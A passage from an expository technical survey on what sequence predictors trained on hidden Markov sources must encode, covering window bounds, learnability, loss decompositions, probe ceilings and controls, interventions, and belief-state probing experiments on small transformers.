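For a hidden Markov model with n states, I is at most log₂ n, because the past affects the future only through the current state. A source with 1,024 hidden states has I of at most 10 bits, so a window of 1,000 tokens limits the error to 0.01 bit per token. The bound does not depend on how many tokens the source's dependencies span.

The proof rests on the fact that the past has only I bits to offer. Pick any moment and call the tokens that follow it X(1), X(2) and so on. The chain rule for mutual information splits what the past reveals about them into a sum, and keeping only the first ℓ terms gives

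I(past; future) ≥ I(past; X(1)) + I(past; X(2) | X(1)) + … + I(past; X(ℓ) | X(1), …, X(ℓ − 1))

Each term measures how much the past would help a predictor that had seen only the tokens since the chosen moment. A window of ℓ tokens includes all of those tokens and reaches further back, so the window predictor's error is no larger than the corresponding term. The ℓ errors therefore sum to at most I, and their average is at most I/ℓ.

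Informally, a predictor with a short window makes a bad prediction only when the next token depends on information outside the window. That token then brings some of the missing information into the window, which can improve the next predictions. Because only I bits are missing in total, the predictor can't keep making bad predictions for long.

The long-gap copy process comes very close to the bound. With m = 98 and the position known, past and future share one bit at 99 of the 100 possible dividing points in a block, so I is 0.99. When the copy is due, a window of 98 tokens falls one token short of the coin. The theorem bounds the error at 0.99/98, or 0.0101 bit per token, and the true error is 0.01. Sharan and colleagues show that their bound is tight using a similar source, which outputs a long run of random bits and then repeats the first few.

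For some sources, a short window captures the long-range structure. Another of the paper's examples is a machine that prints the same string of n bits forever. Its dependencies never fade, but about log n recent tokens are typically enough to find the current place in the string, which determines everything that follows. In the copy process, by contrast, the 98 x's contain no information about the coin. The theorem gives both sources a small average error and does not distinguish them.

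Sharan and colleagues consider the theorem good news for purposes such as low-level text recognition, where the goal is low average error. For natural language they call it "a kind of negative result", because a predictor with no long-range memory can score well on the measure almost everyone uses. They suggest scoring predictions only at selected steps, which they compare to training on question answering instead of language modelling, or giving more credit for uncommon tokens. In the copy process, scoring only the copies would raise the extra loss from ignoring the coin from 0.01 bit to a full bit.

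An optimal predictor can also need a lot of memory when I is small. Sharan and colleagues cite a result that, for some sources, the shortest summary of the past that preserves everything relevant to the future is exponentially longer than I. Such a source has a great many causal states, but a predictor that doesn't distinguish most of them may still have a low average error.

### Differences that are infeasible to learn

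The window theorem concerns the best possible predictor, which a learner must still find. The obvious method is to count how often each token follows each window, but the number of possible windows grows exponentially with their length. Sharan and colleagues show that no fast method works for all sources with few hidden states, if certain problems are as hard as computer scientists believe.

One of those problems is learning a noisy parity. Suppose a source prints 100 random bits and then one more, which records whether the number of 1s in some fixed, secret subset of the 100 positions is odd. The source flips this last bit some of the time, say 4 percent, then starts again with new random bits and the same subset. Sharan and colleagues calculate that a hidden Markov model with 403 states can generate such a stream. Prediction is easy given the subset, since a predictor only has to track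 its position and whether the number of 1s so far in the subset is odd.

A few hundred blocks are almost certainly enough to identify the right subset, because it agrees with the last bit 96 percent of the time and any wrong one agrees half the time. But there are 2^100 subsets to check. A computer could find the right one quickly by solving linear equations if there were no noise, but with noise, the fastest method that Sharan and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/log n) steps for n bits, which is only slightly better than exponential.

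Ignoring the parity in this example increases the loss by under 0.008 bit per token, so a learner that never found it would still have a small average error. Sharan and colleagues make the parities matter more by having the source output many of them after each run of random bits. Missing them then increases the loss per token substantially, and any learner that achieved a small average error could also distinguish noisy parities from pure noise. They prove a similar result for large vocabularies, assuming a conjecture that certain constraint problems are hard.

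These sources are extreme because misreading a single relevant bit reverses the prediction. Sharan and colleagues suggest that sources tolerating some corruption might be easier to learn. Still, training may never find the running parity. Because the parity is a recoverable difference that changes the optimal prediction, observational equivalence would not explain its absence from a network.

### Carrying a difference forward or looking back for it

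A predictor that uses the coin can either carry it forward through all the intervening x's or retrieve it when the copy is due. The network's design determines whether both are possible.

A recurrent network updates its internal state with each token, and the new state depends only on the old state and that token. Suppose that at some point between the coin and the copy, the state is the same whether the coin was a or b. The remaining tokens before the copy are x in both cases, so the states stay the same and the network makes the same prediction for both copies. A recurrent network that predicts the copies correctly must therefore have different states for a and b at every step in between, although the coin is irrelevant to the next token at nearly all of those steps.

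The recurrent networks that *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) constructs for its proofs carry values in this way. Some of their nodes have a "hold" phase, in which each node copies its own value from one step to the next until its scheduled update. Holding a value in a trained network can be difficult. Sharan and colleagues note that stable long short-term memory networks, a common recurrent design, lose information about the past exponentially fast.

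In a transformer, by contrast, the activations at the earlier x's need not carry the coin, because the activations at the coin's own position remain available. At the last x, an attention head can attend to the coin 98 positions back and pass its value to the prediction. Someone who examined only the activations at the fiftieth x might therefore find no sign of the coin, even if the transformer predicts every copy perfectly.

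*Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (Hao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) constructs a transformer whose first attention layer copies the previous token to each position. The second layer copies what the first gathered, adding the two tokens before that. Each further layer doubles the number of tokens collected, so about log L layers are enough to collect the last L tokens. Later layers fit a prediction rule to example sequences in the input and apply it to the collected tokens. The network computes each prediction afresh from this window, without storing a belief state that it updates from token to token.

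Their construction also covers hidden Markov models in which a single observation cannot reveal the state but several in a row can. Write P(b) for the list of probabilities that a belief b gives to all possible sequences of the next k tokens, and measure the distance between two lists by adding up the absolute differences. Hao and colleagues assume that there is some positive number γ such that, for all beliefs b and b′,

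distance between P(b) and P(b′) ≥ γ × distance between b and b′

This is stricter than requiring that no two different beliefs be equivalent at horizon k. A small γ means that the difference between two beliefs has only a slight effect on the distribution of the next k tokens.

Under this condition and some others, including a limit on the complexity of the hidden transitions, they prove that a transformer exists whose predictions are close to optimal. The error from using a window of L tokens shrinks exponentially in γ⁴L, so halving γ makes the required window sixteen times as long. Other parts of the error bound grow with the number of possible sequences of k tokens. The theorem does not establish whether training would find such a transformer.

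The original copy process satisfies the condition with two tokens, and three symbols give nine possible two-token sequences. With 98 x's in the gap, γ is zero for every k up to 98, and at k = 99 there are 3^99 sequences, or about 10^47. The bound is then useless, even though one attention head could retrieve the coin. Theorems that cover a whole class of sources can greatly overstate the difficulty of a particular one.

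Although a transformer can look back at earlier tokens when a later prediction depends on them, training might still lead it to carry the coin forward. Rofin and colleagues use the training signal to investigate how features that serve only later tokens arise.

### Which distinctions lower the next-token loss

The increase in prediction loss from ignoring the coin is a special case of a formula in Dalla Riva (2026), *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*. The setup has a finite number of world states, each with a known probability. A world state w determines a distribution over the next token for each context c. An encoding assigns a code to every world state and may give several states the same code. A decoder then predicts the next token from the code and the context.

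Write W for the world state, C for the context, X for the code and Y for the next token. With the best possible decoder, the average loss is

H(Y | C, X) = H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains given the world state. The second is the excess loss from merging states. The equation follows from the chain rule because the world state determines the code.

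A decoder that sees only the code does best by predicting the average of the merged states' distributions. The excess is the average divergence of those distributions from that average, which statisticians call a weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is zero exactly when any two states with the same code give the same next-token distribution in every context that has a positive probability in training (or, with infinitely many contexts, in all but a negligible set).

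For the long-gap copy process, let the world state be the last coin the machine printed and the context be the position in the block. In all but one of the m + 2 positions, both coins give the same next-token distribution. At the copy, the next token is certain to be a for one coin and b for the other. The average of these two distributions is fifty-fifty, and each diverges from it by one bit. The excess from merging the two coins is therefore 1/(m + 2), as before.

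An encoding with zero excess must keep every distinction that training contexts require, but it may keep others. Both pragmatic and detached encodings therefore reach the minimum loss. Dalla Riva shows that the simplest encoding with minimum loss keeps only the required distinctions, so it is pragmatic. If something in training also favours simple encodings, the distinctions that contribute least to prediction are lost first. Merging the two values of the coin shortens the code by one bit and, with 98 x's, raises the prediction loss by only 0.01 bit per token.

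The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The encoding reads the world state directly, and the context is independent of that state. A real sequence predictor has to infer the state from the context.
- The encoding is the same in every context. Dalla Riva argues that a transformer with frozen weights satisfies this but that one with separate fine-tuning for each task doesn't.
- The decoder is the best possible one for the encoding.
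- The result describes the encodings that minimise the loss. It does not establish that gradient descent reaches one of them.

The first assumption matters most for hidden states. For example, the formula assigns value to encoding the richer copy machine's reserve coin, although no predictor can encode it. When applying the theory to transformers, Dalla Riva adds text that gives evidence about the world state. If two states produce the same text, the transformer gives the same output for both and cannot reach the first term of the formula. The formula therefore gives the right value for encoding a difference only if that difference shows in the tokens.

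Dalla Riva also proves a result about learning from a finite sample. Let g be the smallest excess loss that any encoding incurs by merging states it should have kept apart. Suppose the possible losses are bounded, the learner's training loss is within g of the lowest achievable, and the sample is large enough. Then, with high probability, the learner's encoding keeps every required distinction. The sample size in the bound grows as 1/g² when the learner minimises its training loss exactly. In the copy process, lengthening the gap from one x to 98 shrinks g from a third of a bit to 0.01 bit, which raises that sample size about 1,100-fold. At the longer gap, the result does not guarantee that a network with a training loss 0.02 bits above the minimum has encoded the coin. Dalla Riva calls the sample bound "mainly conceptual", unless the possible encodings are few and g is not too small.

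It is unclear how many distinctions in real text resemble the long-gap coin. Dalla Riva suggests that the validity of a proof, the correctness of a program and consistency over a long text leave only weak traces in the next token. That is plausible, but the theorem does not cover the size of those traces. Dalla Riva also cites a counterexample to any simple rule about distance: a language model that learned from next-token prediction to track the length of the current line so that it could predict where the line would break.

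### Agents with one-step goals

Horizons matter in a similar way for systems that act. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask whether an agent can pursue many goals without learning how its environment works. Their environments have finitely many states, and the agent fully observes the current one. From a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. They define a world model as an approximation of these transition probabilities.

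A goal in their sense can be a series of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action in another. Its depth is the number of sub-goals. Suppose an agent achieves every goal of depth up to N at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Richens and colleagues prove that someone who sees only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can work out any transition probability P with an error of at most

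√(2P(1 − P) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an optimal agent and a transition with probability one half, the error is at most 0.1 when N is 51 and at most 0.01 when N is 5,001.

The proof uses the agent's choices to estimate a transition probability. Suppose the agent must choose between two combined goals. One is to start with action a and then see a particular transition succeed at most k times in 100 attempts. The other is to start with action b and then see it succeed more than k times. The agent's first action shows which outcome is more likely, though only roughly if the agent is not optimal. As k rises from zero, the agent switches from action b to action a when k is near the typical number of successes. Dividing the value of k at the switch by 100 gives an estimate of the transition probability.

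Richens and colleagues then consider agents whose goals concern only the next state. They prove that even if such an agent is optimal, its choices put no limits on any transition probability. Suppose that in each state, all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal for every one-step goal, whatever the probabilities of the next states, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any value of a given transition probability between 0 and 1.

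The choices can still show how actions compare. If an optimal agent picks action a over action b to reach a certain state, a must be at least as likely as b to lead there. But an agent with one-step goals doesn't need to encode either probability. It needs only the coarsest abstraction that Li, Cao and Cheung describe, one that preserves only which action is best. Goals with many steps require more because the agent must compare one probability with the results of repeated attempts.

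Next-token predictors may still need world models, because they output probabilities, whereas an agent outputs only a choice. If the tokens were the full states of the environment and the actions taken, an accurate next-token predictor would itself be a world model by Richens and colleagues' definition. In both cases, though, a one-step task can leave out information that a longer task requires.

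Richens and colleagues tested their method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. For the agents with the most experience, the average error was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.031 with goals of depth 200. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. However, the agents planned with an explicit model learned from experience. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can recover an existing model, not whether one emerges in agents without a built-in model.

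The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible when it sees only part of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the result can be extended to that case.

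## What a probe for hidden state can and cannot show

The proofs place bounds on what a sequence predictor can and must encode. To find out what a particular network encodes, researchers usually train a probe on its activations and measure how often the probe identifies the hidden state correctly. That score is hard to interpret without knowing the highest score any probe could achieve, which depends on the generator, not the network.

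### The probe ceiling

Suppose a probe guesses the hidden state from the activations. For any given history x, the activations carry no information about the state beyond what x carries, and neither does the guess. The probability of a correct guess after x is therefore

P(correct | x) = Σₛ P(guess = s | x) P(s | x) ≤ maxₛ P(s | x)

since a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Averaging over all histories X gives the *probe ceiling*:

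ceiling = E[maxₛ P(s | X)]

This is the expected value of the largest probability in the belief state. It applies to a probe of any size on any network, trained or untrained.

In the richer copy machine, just after the first token of a block, the history determines the current and previous coins, so the ceiling on probe accuracy is 100 percent for each. The belief state gives even odds for the next coin and for the colour, so the ceiling for each of those is 50 percent.

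If a token is a noisy sign of the state, the ceiling on a probe's accuracy lies between chance and 100 percent. Suppose a state has two equally likely values, and one token matches the state 80 percent of the time. Whichever token appears, the matching value has probability (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, so the ceiling is 80 percent. A second token of the same kind leaves the ceiling at 80 percent. The two tokens agree 68 percent of the time, which raises the larger probability to 94 percent, and when they disagree, the two values are equally likely. But the average uncertainty about the state falls from 0.72 to 0.54 bits. Accuracy alone can therefore miss information that a probe for the belief state would detect.

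The ceiling should also be compared with the accuracy of the best guess that ignores the tokens. If the machine chose red nine times in ten, the ceiling for the colour would be 90 percent, and a probe could reach it by always answering "red".

Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, reports ceilings on how accurately probes can name the hidden state in small transformers trained on three sources. Each source has four hidden states and six tokens. The sources have the same transition probabilities but differ in how well the tokens reveal the state. The ceilings were 55.7, 51.7 and 38.0 percent, and linear probes scored 55.1, 51.2 and 37.0 percent. Comparing these scores with 100 percent instead of the ceilings would badly misjudge the networks. The last score is less impressive than it looks, though, because the transition probabilities imply that the source spends about 37 percent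 of its time in its most common state. Always naming that state would do about as well as the probe.

### Reading a score for each kind of hidden information

Each part of the copy machine's state belongs to a different kind of hidden information, and the same score means something different for each.

| Part of the state | Ceiling | A score near 100% | A score near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current coin: recoverable and needed | 100% | Fits a pragmatic or a detached encoding | The network predicts badly, or the probe missed the record |
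| Previous coin: recoverable but not needed | 100% | Favours a detached encoding, if the controls hold | Favours a pragmatic encoding, if the probe would have found a record |
| Next coin: useful but not recoverable | 50% | A leak or a flawed split of the data | No evidence about the network |
| Colour: neither useful nor recoverable | 50% | A leak or a flawed split of the data | No evidence about the network |

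A network that copies coins correctly must have the current coin somewhere in the activations it uses. If a probe can't find it, the researcher may have chosen the wrong position or layer, or the network may encode the coin in a form that the probe can't read. Finding the coin doesn't favor either side of the debate, because both expected it. Finding it just before the copy is due is even less informative, because the coin can already be read from the network's output. Li and colleagues call a world model "emergent" only if no comparably simple function can read it from the output.

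A score above the ceiling comes from a mistake in the experiment or from luck. An indexing error might pair the machine's next coin, recorded at one step, with activations from the next block, when the coin has already appeared in the tokens. The colour can also leak, because it stays the same for a whole run. If positions from one run appear in both the training and the test data, a large probe can identify the run from its coins and output the colour it memorised in training. Keeping each run in only one of the two sets prevents this. As for luck, the score for the colour has a standard error of five points with 100 independent test runs, and taking more tokens from the same runs does not reduce it.

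So of the four parts, only the previous coin can distinguish a pragmatic encoding from a detached one, and a high score for it could still have other explanations.

### Residue of the input

The previous coin was an input token, and activations carry information about input tokens whether or not the network uses it. Even in a transformer with random weights, attention mixes earlier tokens into later positions, and a probe can learn to separate them. The probe may therefore be detecting only that the coin was in the input.

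To check this, researchers can run the same probe on an untrained network of the same design and on the raw tokens. Abdullah X did both with probes for the belief state. On the source of medium difficulty, the beliefs recovered by the probe diverged from the correct ones by an average of 0.0246 with the trained network and 0.0247 with an untrained one. A probe given only the last four tokens had a lower divergence, 0.0114. The belief state was easy to read from the trained networks, but training had not made it easier.

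*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a small transformer whose attention layer gathers recent tokens into a window that a linear probe can read. The network's predictions closely match those of the best linear predictor for an eight-token window. When recent tokens nearly determine the belief state, a network that stores those tokens will also pass a test for belief states.

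Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if the kind of simple function that reads it from the network could not also read it from the raw input. In their example, a network sees one measurement per step of a system with n variables. Takens's theorem shows that, under mild conditions, any 2n + 1 successive measurements contain a smoothly distorted copy of the system's full state, so finding that copy inside the network is not evidence that the network learned it.

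This criterion is too strict for the previous coin, because a probe on the raw tokens can always read it from a known position. A fairer test measures how much information about the coin a probe can recover from the activations at a single later position. If training raises that probe's score, it has strengthened the network's record of the coin, and if the score falls, the network has learned to discard that information.

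### Computation inside the probe

A powerful probe could compute the answer itself from activations that contain only the information needed to work it out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk on ELMo, an early language network that represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the sentence. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech from these numbers. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. A probe can predict these tags well only by memorising each word's tag.

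A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its *selectivity*, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe's score on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting that probe's hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its score on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

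*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. For hidden states, a selective probe could still be reading information left over from the input. Low selectivity is also ambiguous. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74 percent on random tags, although other tests in the paper suggested that the probe itself contributed little to its performance. If a network clearly encodes each word's identity, random tags are easy to memorise, so a high score on random tags can come from the network as well as the probe.

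In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues reject the preference for small probes. They argue that every probe underestimates how much information the activations contain, so the best-performing probe gives the closest estimate of that amount. They also apply the data-processing inequality to BERT, another language network, and conclude that its activations cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. *Conditional probing* (2021) accepts the inequality but concludes that measuring total information is the wrong goal. A network can be useful by making information easier to extract, so the paper measures what a given type of probe can extract beyond a baseline. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) also measures the effort of extraction, along with the probe's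 accuracy.

Someone who claims that the network still encodes the previous coin should use a weak probe, which has little capacity to work out the coin itself. But a weak probe might miss information that is there, so a claim that the network no longer encodes the coin requires a strong probe.

### Needs at other positions, and interventions

A distinction that looks useless at one position may matter at another. Just after the first token of a block, a researcher who considered only the next token would conclude that the current coin is unneeded and mistake a pragmatic record of it for a detached one. When the generator is known, the test on the observable subspace determines whether a distinction matters for prediction at any horizon. It shows that the previous coin is never needed.

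That test concerns an optimal predictor, but a real network might use the previous coin by mistake. To find out, researchers can change the activations so that the probe reads the other value, then check whether the network's predictions change at any later position. If they do, the network is using the coin.

If intervening on the activations doesn't change the network's predictions, the intervention may have missed the network's own representation of the hidden state. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) demonstrates this with a three-state hidden Markov model, one of the sources that Shai and colleagues used. An ordinary linear probe read the belief state from the trained transformer almost perfectly, but moving the activations along the probe's directions barely affected the predictions.

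The cause lies in how linear regression sets its weights. Along each of the activations' principal directions, which are uncorrelated with one another, the weight is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, a direction that hardly varies can get an enormous weight from a slight correlation with the target. In this transformer, a single direction with almost no variance held over 90 percent of the probe's squared weight. Emneby and colleagues then chose the penalty that made interventions work best. The probe's reading error rose from 0.0001 to 0.004, but the error in the predictions after an intervention fell from 0.214 to 0.002. New data would not have exposed the faulty probe, which also read held-out sequences more accurately than the penalised one.

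Deleting a record is difficult too. Many researchers remove the direction that a probe found and check whether the network still performs its task. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a new probe after each such deletion and found that it recovered the original accuracy. This can happen if a network stores a value y twice, as (y, y), because deleting the copy that the probe reads leaves the other intact. Jiang instead removed one direction after another until no linear probe beat chance. Two pretrained models then lost 71 and 89 percent of their relative accuracy, compared with less than 3 percent after removing the same number of random directions. Even then, a network could still store the value in a form that no linear probe detects.

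Interventions can miss a detached encoding. Li and colleagues count a world model as "causal" only if it helps determine some aspect of the output, which is a sensible requirement for a distinction that the task needs. But an optimal predictor's output cannot depend on the previous coin, so a record of that coin would fail the requirement even if the network stored it perfectly. The requirement would therefore exclude the only kind of record that could distinguish a detached encoding from a pragmatic one.

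### Arbitrary labels

The researcher chooses the names of the hidden states, so renaming them changes neither the process nor the uncertainty about it. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) therefore proposes permuting the labels of a hidden Markov model's states, recomputing the correct beliefs, and confirming that the network's uncertainty still matches. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) describes the wider problem as recovering the true hidden variables when two models produce the same observations.

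Generators that fit the same data can differ in more than the names of their states, so researchers can interpret the same activations differently. Suppose a probe finds the previous coin in a network trained on the copy process. A researcher who believes the generator is the 48-state machine will report that the network represents a part of the hidden state that it doesn't need. A researcher who believes it is the five-state machine, which has no such part, will report that the network has stored an old token.

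Researchers who assume different generators can still agree on which histories the network separates and which it merges, because this does not depend on which of the fitting generators they assume. They can also agree that the network separates more histories than prediction requires, since all of these generators have the same causal states. If the researcher recorded the machine's actual states, a probe can link the activations to those states by name. The names come from the records, and the network would have been the same if another equivalent machine had produced its training data.

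The choice of labels can also decide whether a linear probe succeeds. Early work on a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello seemed to show that it encoded the board nonlinearly. *actually othello gpt has a linear emergent world* reports that a linear probe can read the board because the network encodes whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert either label to the other. But the direction that means "black" on one turn means "white" on the next, so a single linear probe for "black" fails across both players' turns. Researchers should therefore try other labels that carry the same information before concluding that a network lacks it.

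### Identifiability as a match between observation and task

In *Task-Aware Identifiability*, Jiao, Ho and colleagues (2026) analyze what anyone can recover by comparing two ways of grouping states, by the distribution of observations they give and by the answer a task requires for them. The task is identifiable exactly when states that give the same distribution of observations always require the same answer.

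If states that are indistinguishable from observations always have the same answer, knowing which group of indistinguishable states the system is in is enough to determine the answer. If two such states have different answers, any method that uses only the observations, including a neural network, gives each answer with the same probability in both states, so it cannot always be right about both. Jiao and colleagues describe the condition that indistinguishable states share an answer as standard, and offer it as the first step in diagnosing why a system fails.

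One example uses two fair coins, A and B. Each observation matches A 80 percent of the time and is unrelated to B. The best possible error in guessing A falls from 20 percent with one observation to about 5 in 100 million with 64, while the error for B stays at 50 percent. With 16 observations, giving the learner more capacity reduced its error for A from 50 percent to 0.4 percent but did not reduce its error for B. Only a new kind of observation that depended on B reduced that error.

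In another version, a learner has to guess both coins, each worth half the score. It has eight observations, which reach it through a representation that flips each one with probability 0.2, and 50 training examples. Its average error of 33.5 percent splits into four parts:

- 25.0 points because the observations carry nothing about B
- 1.7 points because eight observations leave some doubt about A
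- 6.0 points because the representation corrupts the observations
- 0.8 points because the learner had few examples

If the learner is a probe and the representation is a network, the first two parts together make up the gap between a perfect score and the probe ceiling, which here is 73.3 percent. The network causes the third part of the loss, and the probe causes the fourth. A researcher with only the raw score might attribute all 33.5 lost points to the network, although it caused 6 of them.

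The comparison has to be made twice to cover both pragmatic and detached encodings. Using the probe's target as the task shows whether any probe could succeed, and using prediction as the task shows which distinctions the network needs. The previous coin is a useful target because histories that differ in it can be told apart by observation but don't need to be told apart for prediction.

### A worked test

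The test uses the richer copy machine with eight x's between each coin and its copy. A recurrent network with a state of 128 numbers learns to predict the next token. This network suits the test better than a transformer, which could retrieve a coin from an earlier position.

The probe reads the state after the eighth x. The current coin last appeared eight tokens earlier and the previous coin nine, so residue should affect them about equally. The network needs the current coin for its next prediction but no longer needs the previous one.

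Each string has 20 complete blocks before the one with the reading, which allows over a million coin histories. Short strings would ruin the test because three coins, for example, have only eight possible histories, and a linear probe on 128 numbers can usually fit any labelling of eight points. The researcher takes one reading per string and uses 10,000 strings to train the probe and another 10,000 to test it. If the probe's predictions are no better than chance, its test score should fall between 49 and 51 percent about 95 percent of the time.

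The score for the previous coin needs three baselines:

- **An untrained network** of the same design measures residue.
- **Random labels**, one for each pattern of the last ten coins, measure how much the probe can memorise.
- **A comparison network** learns from a modified machine. After half of its blocks, chosen at random, this machine prints q and then the coin from the block before the one that has just ended. This network does need the previous coin, so it shows whether the probe can find the coin when a network has kept it.

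The researcher can also use the comparison network to choose the probe's penalty for the interventions, by checking that changing the recorded coin there changes the answer after q. In the main network, the same change should not affect any prediction. If it does, the network is using the coin, and a high score is no longer evidence of a detached encoding.

| Target | Ceiling | Expected if pragmatic | Expected if detached |
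|---|---|---|---|
| Current coin | 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Previous coin | 100% | Near 50% | Near 100%, well above the untrained network |
| Next coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Colour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Previous coin, in the comparison network | 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |

The result supports either side only if the other four rows come out as expected. A low score for the current coin, or for the previous coin in the comparison network, would mean the probe or the training had failed. A high score for the next coin or the colour would mean a leak. If the untrained network scores near 100 percent on the previous coin, residue alone could explain a high score, and the researcher should repeat the test with more x's.

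A low score for the previous coin supports a pragmatic encoding only if larger probes also fail to recover the coin. A high score supports a detached encoding only if the probe is linear and does poorly on the random labels. An intermediate score, such as 75 percent compared with 60 percent for the untrained network, would mean that training had made the previous coin easier to recover, but not fully recoverable.

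Even if a probe clearly recovers the previous coin, the network may store that coin only because it has spare capacity, since one extra coin takes up little of a state of 128 numbers. The researcher can test this by retraining the network with smaller and smaller states. If the probe can no longer recover the previous coin while the network still copies the current one correctly, the network kept the unneeded coin only while it had space for it.

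## Experiments on networks trained on hidden Markov sources

A researcher who builds the source can calculate the correct belief state after every string, and so knows what an ideal probe would output. Most experiments of this kind follow Shai and colleagues in fitting a linear map from a small network's activations to those belief states.

How much a good fit shows depends on the source. If the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, any network that predicts the next token well must contain that state, at least in its output. To show that a network encodes more than the next-token probabilities, researchers need a source in which different belief states give the same next-token probabilities. To show that it encodes more than prediction needs at any horizon, they need a source with a detail that the tokens reveal but no later token depends on.

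### Belief states in a small transformer

Shai and colleagues first used Mess3, a source with three hidden states and three tokens. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) describes a version in which the machine stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then prints the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. An observer is never certain of the state. Each belief about the state is a point in a triangle with one corner per state, and the beliefs that strings of tokens can produce form a fractal.

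The transformer's residual stream had 64 numbers at each position. A linear map from the last layer's activations to the triangle reproduced the fractal in fine detail. When Shai and colleagues fitted the map on 20 percent of the inputs, it had about the same error on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs before fitting, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually over training.

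However, experiments on Mess3 cannot show that a network encodes more than it needs to predict the next token. If an observer assigns probability b to one of the states, the matching token comes next with probability 0.114 + 0.659b. The same rule holds for all three tokens, so the belief can be calculated from the next-token probabilities. A network that predicts Mess3 well must therefore encode the belief. The only open question was whether a linear map could recover it from the network's activations, since the last layer is used to compute the logarithms of the probabilities rather than the probabilities themselves.

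The second source, Random-Random-XOR, is more informative. It generates blocks of three bits. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The source has five hidden states, but an observer who starts mid-stream must also work out where the blocks begin, which leads to 36 possible belief states. Many of these share a next-token forecast. Suppose the observer knows that the last bit was the first of a block. Whether that bit was 0 or 1, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the next two bits together will be 00 or 11 if it was 0, and 01 or 10 if it was 1.

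On this source, a linear map from any single layer, including the last, failed to recover the belief states, but a linear map from all the layers combined succeeded. Shai and colleagues then compared the distances between belief states in the network's representation with the distances between the true beliefs and with those between the correct next-token forecasts. The distances between true beliefs explained 95 percent of the variation (an R² of 0.95), while the distances between forecasts explained 31 percent.

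That contrast makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is. The regression picked out these representations by fitting them to the beliefs, so belief distances will match better if it fits at all. The main evidence is that a linear map could fit the beliefs, and that its error fell as the network's predictions improved. The failure in the last layer also makes sense, because that layer only has to produce the next-token forecast and can merge beliefs that give the same forecast.

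So the network encodes more than the next token requires, but all of it is useful for prediction. For Random-Random-XOR, the observable subspace has one dimension at horizon 0 and gains one with each further token, until it reaches all five at horizon 4. Any two different beliefs about the hidden state therefore lead to different probabilities for some sequence of at most four tokens. A pragmatic encoding with a horizon of four tokens would keep all 36 belief states, as would a detached encoding.

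The regression also could not have detected information that prediction doesn't need, because its only target was the belief state. Once an observer is sure where the blocks begin, the bits of finished blocks don't help predict later tokens, so the belief state doesn't include them, though the activations might.

The proof that a predictor must carry distinctions between belief states forward applies to recurrent networks, and Shai and colleagues hypothesize that the same holds for transformers. They also cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts Random-Random-XOR perfectly although no linear map recovers the belief states from it. Optimal prediction therefore does not require the linear encoding that training tends to produce.

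*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that similar encodings occur in recurrent networks as well as transformers. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) used two hidden processes that influence each other, and a linear map recovered the belief about each with an R² of at least 0.992.

### Sources with no finite list of hidden states

Researchers usually describe these results as showing a network's beliefs about the hidden states, but many generators with different states produce the same tokens. Riechers and colleagues chose two sources for which it is hard to treat any one set of states as the real one.

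A single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, can generate the Bloch Walk, a four-token process that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. A qubit's state is a point in a ball, but only a flat disk through the centre matters for this source. An observer's belief starts at the centre of the disk. Tokens 0 and 1 move it towards opposite ends of one axis, and tokens 2 and 3 towards opposite ends of the other. The disk has no corners, unlike the shape filled by beliefs about a finite list of states, which has one corner for each state.

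The other source, the Moon process, also cannot be modeled with any finite quantum memory. It does have a three-dimensional description of the kind that Jaeger and Balasubramanian allow, in which the numbers need not be probabilities. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out that every distribution over token sequences has a description of this kind if there is no limit on the description's size.

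Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network on Mess3 and on both of these sources. They fitted one linear map from all layers to the beliefs of the smallest exact description, and another to the beliefs of a classical approximation that uses only the last three tokens. To compare the two, they calculated the cosine of the angle between each pair of beliefs, both in the target description and in the fitted map's output.

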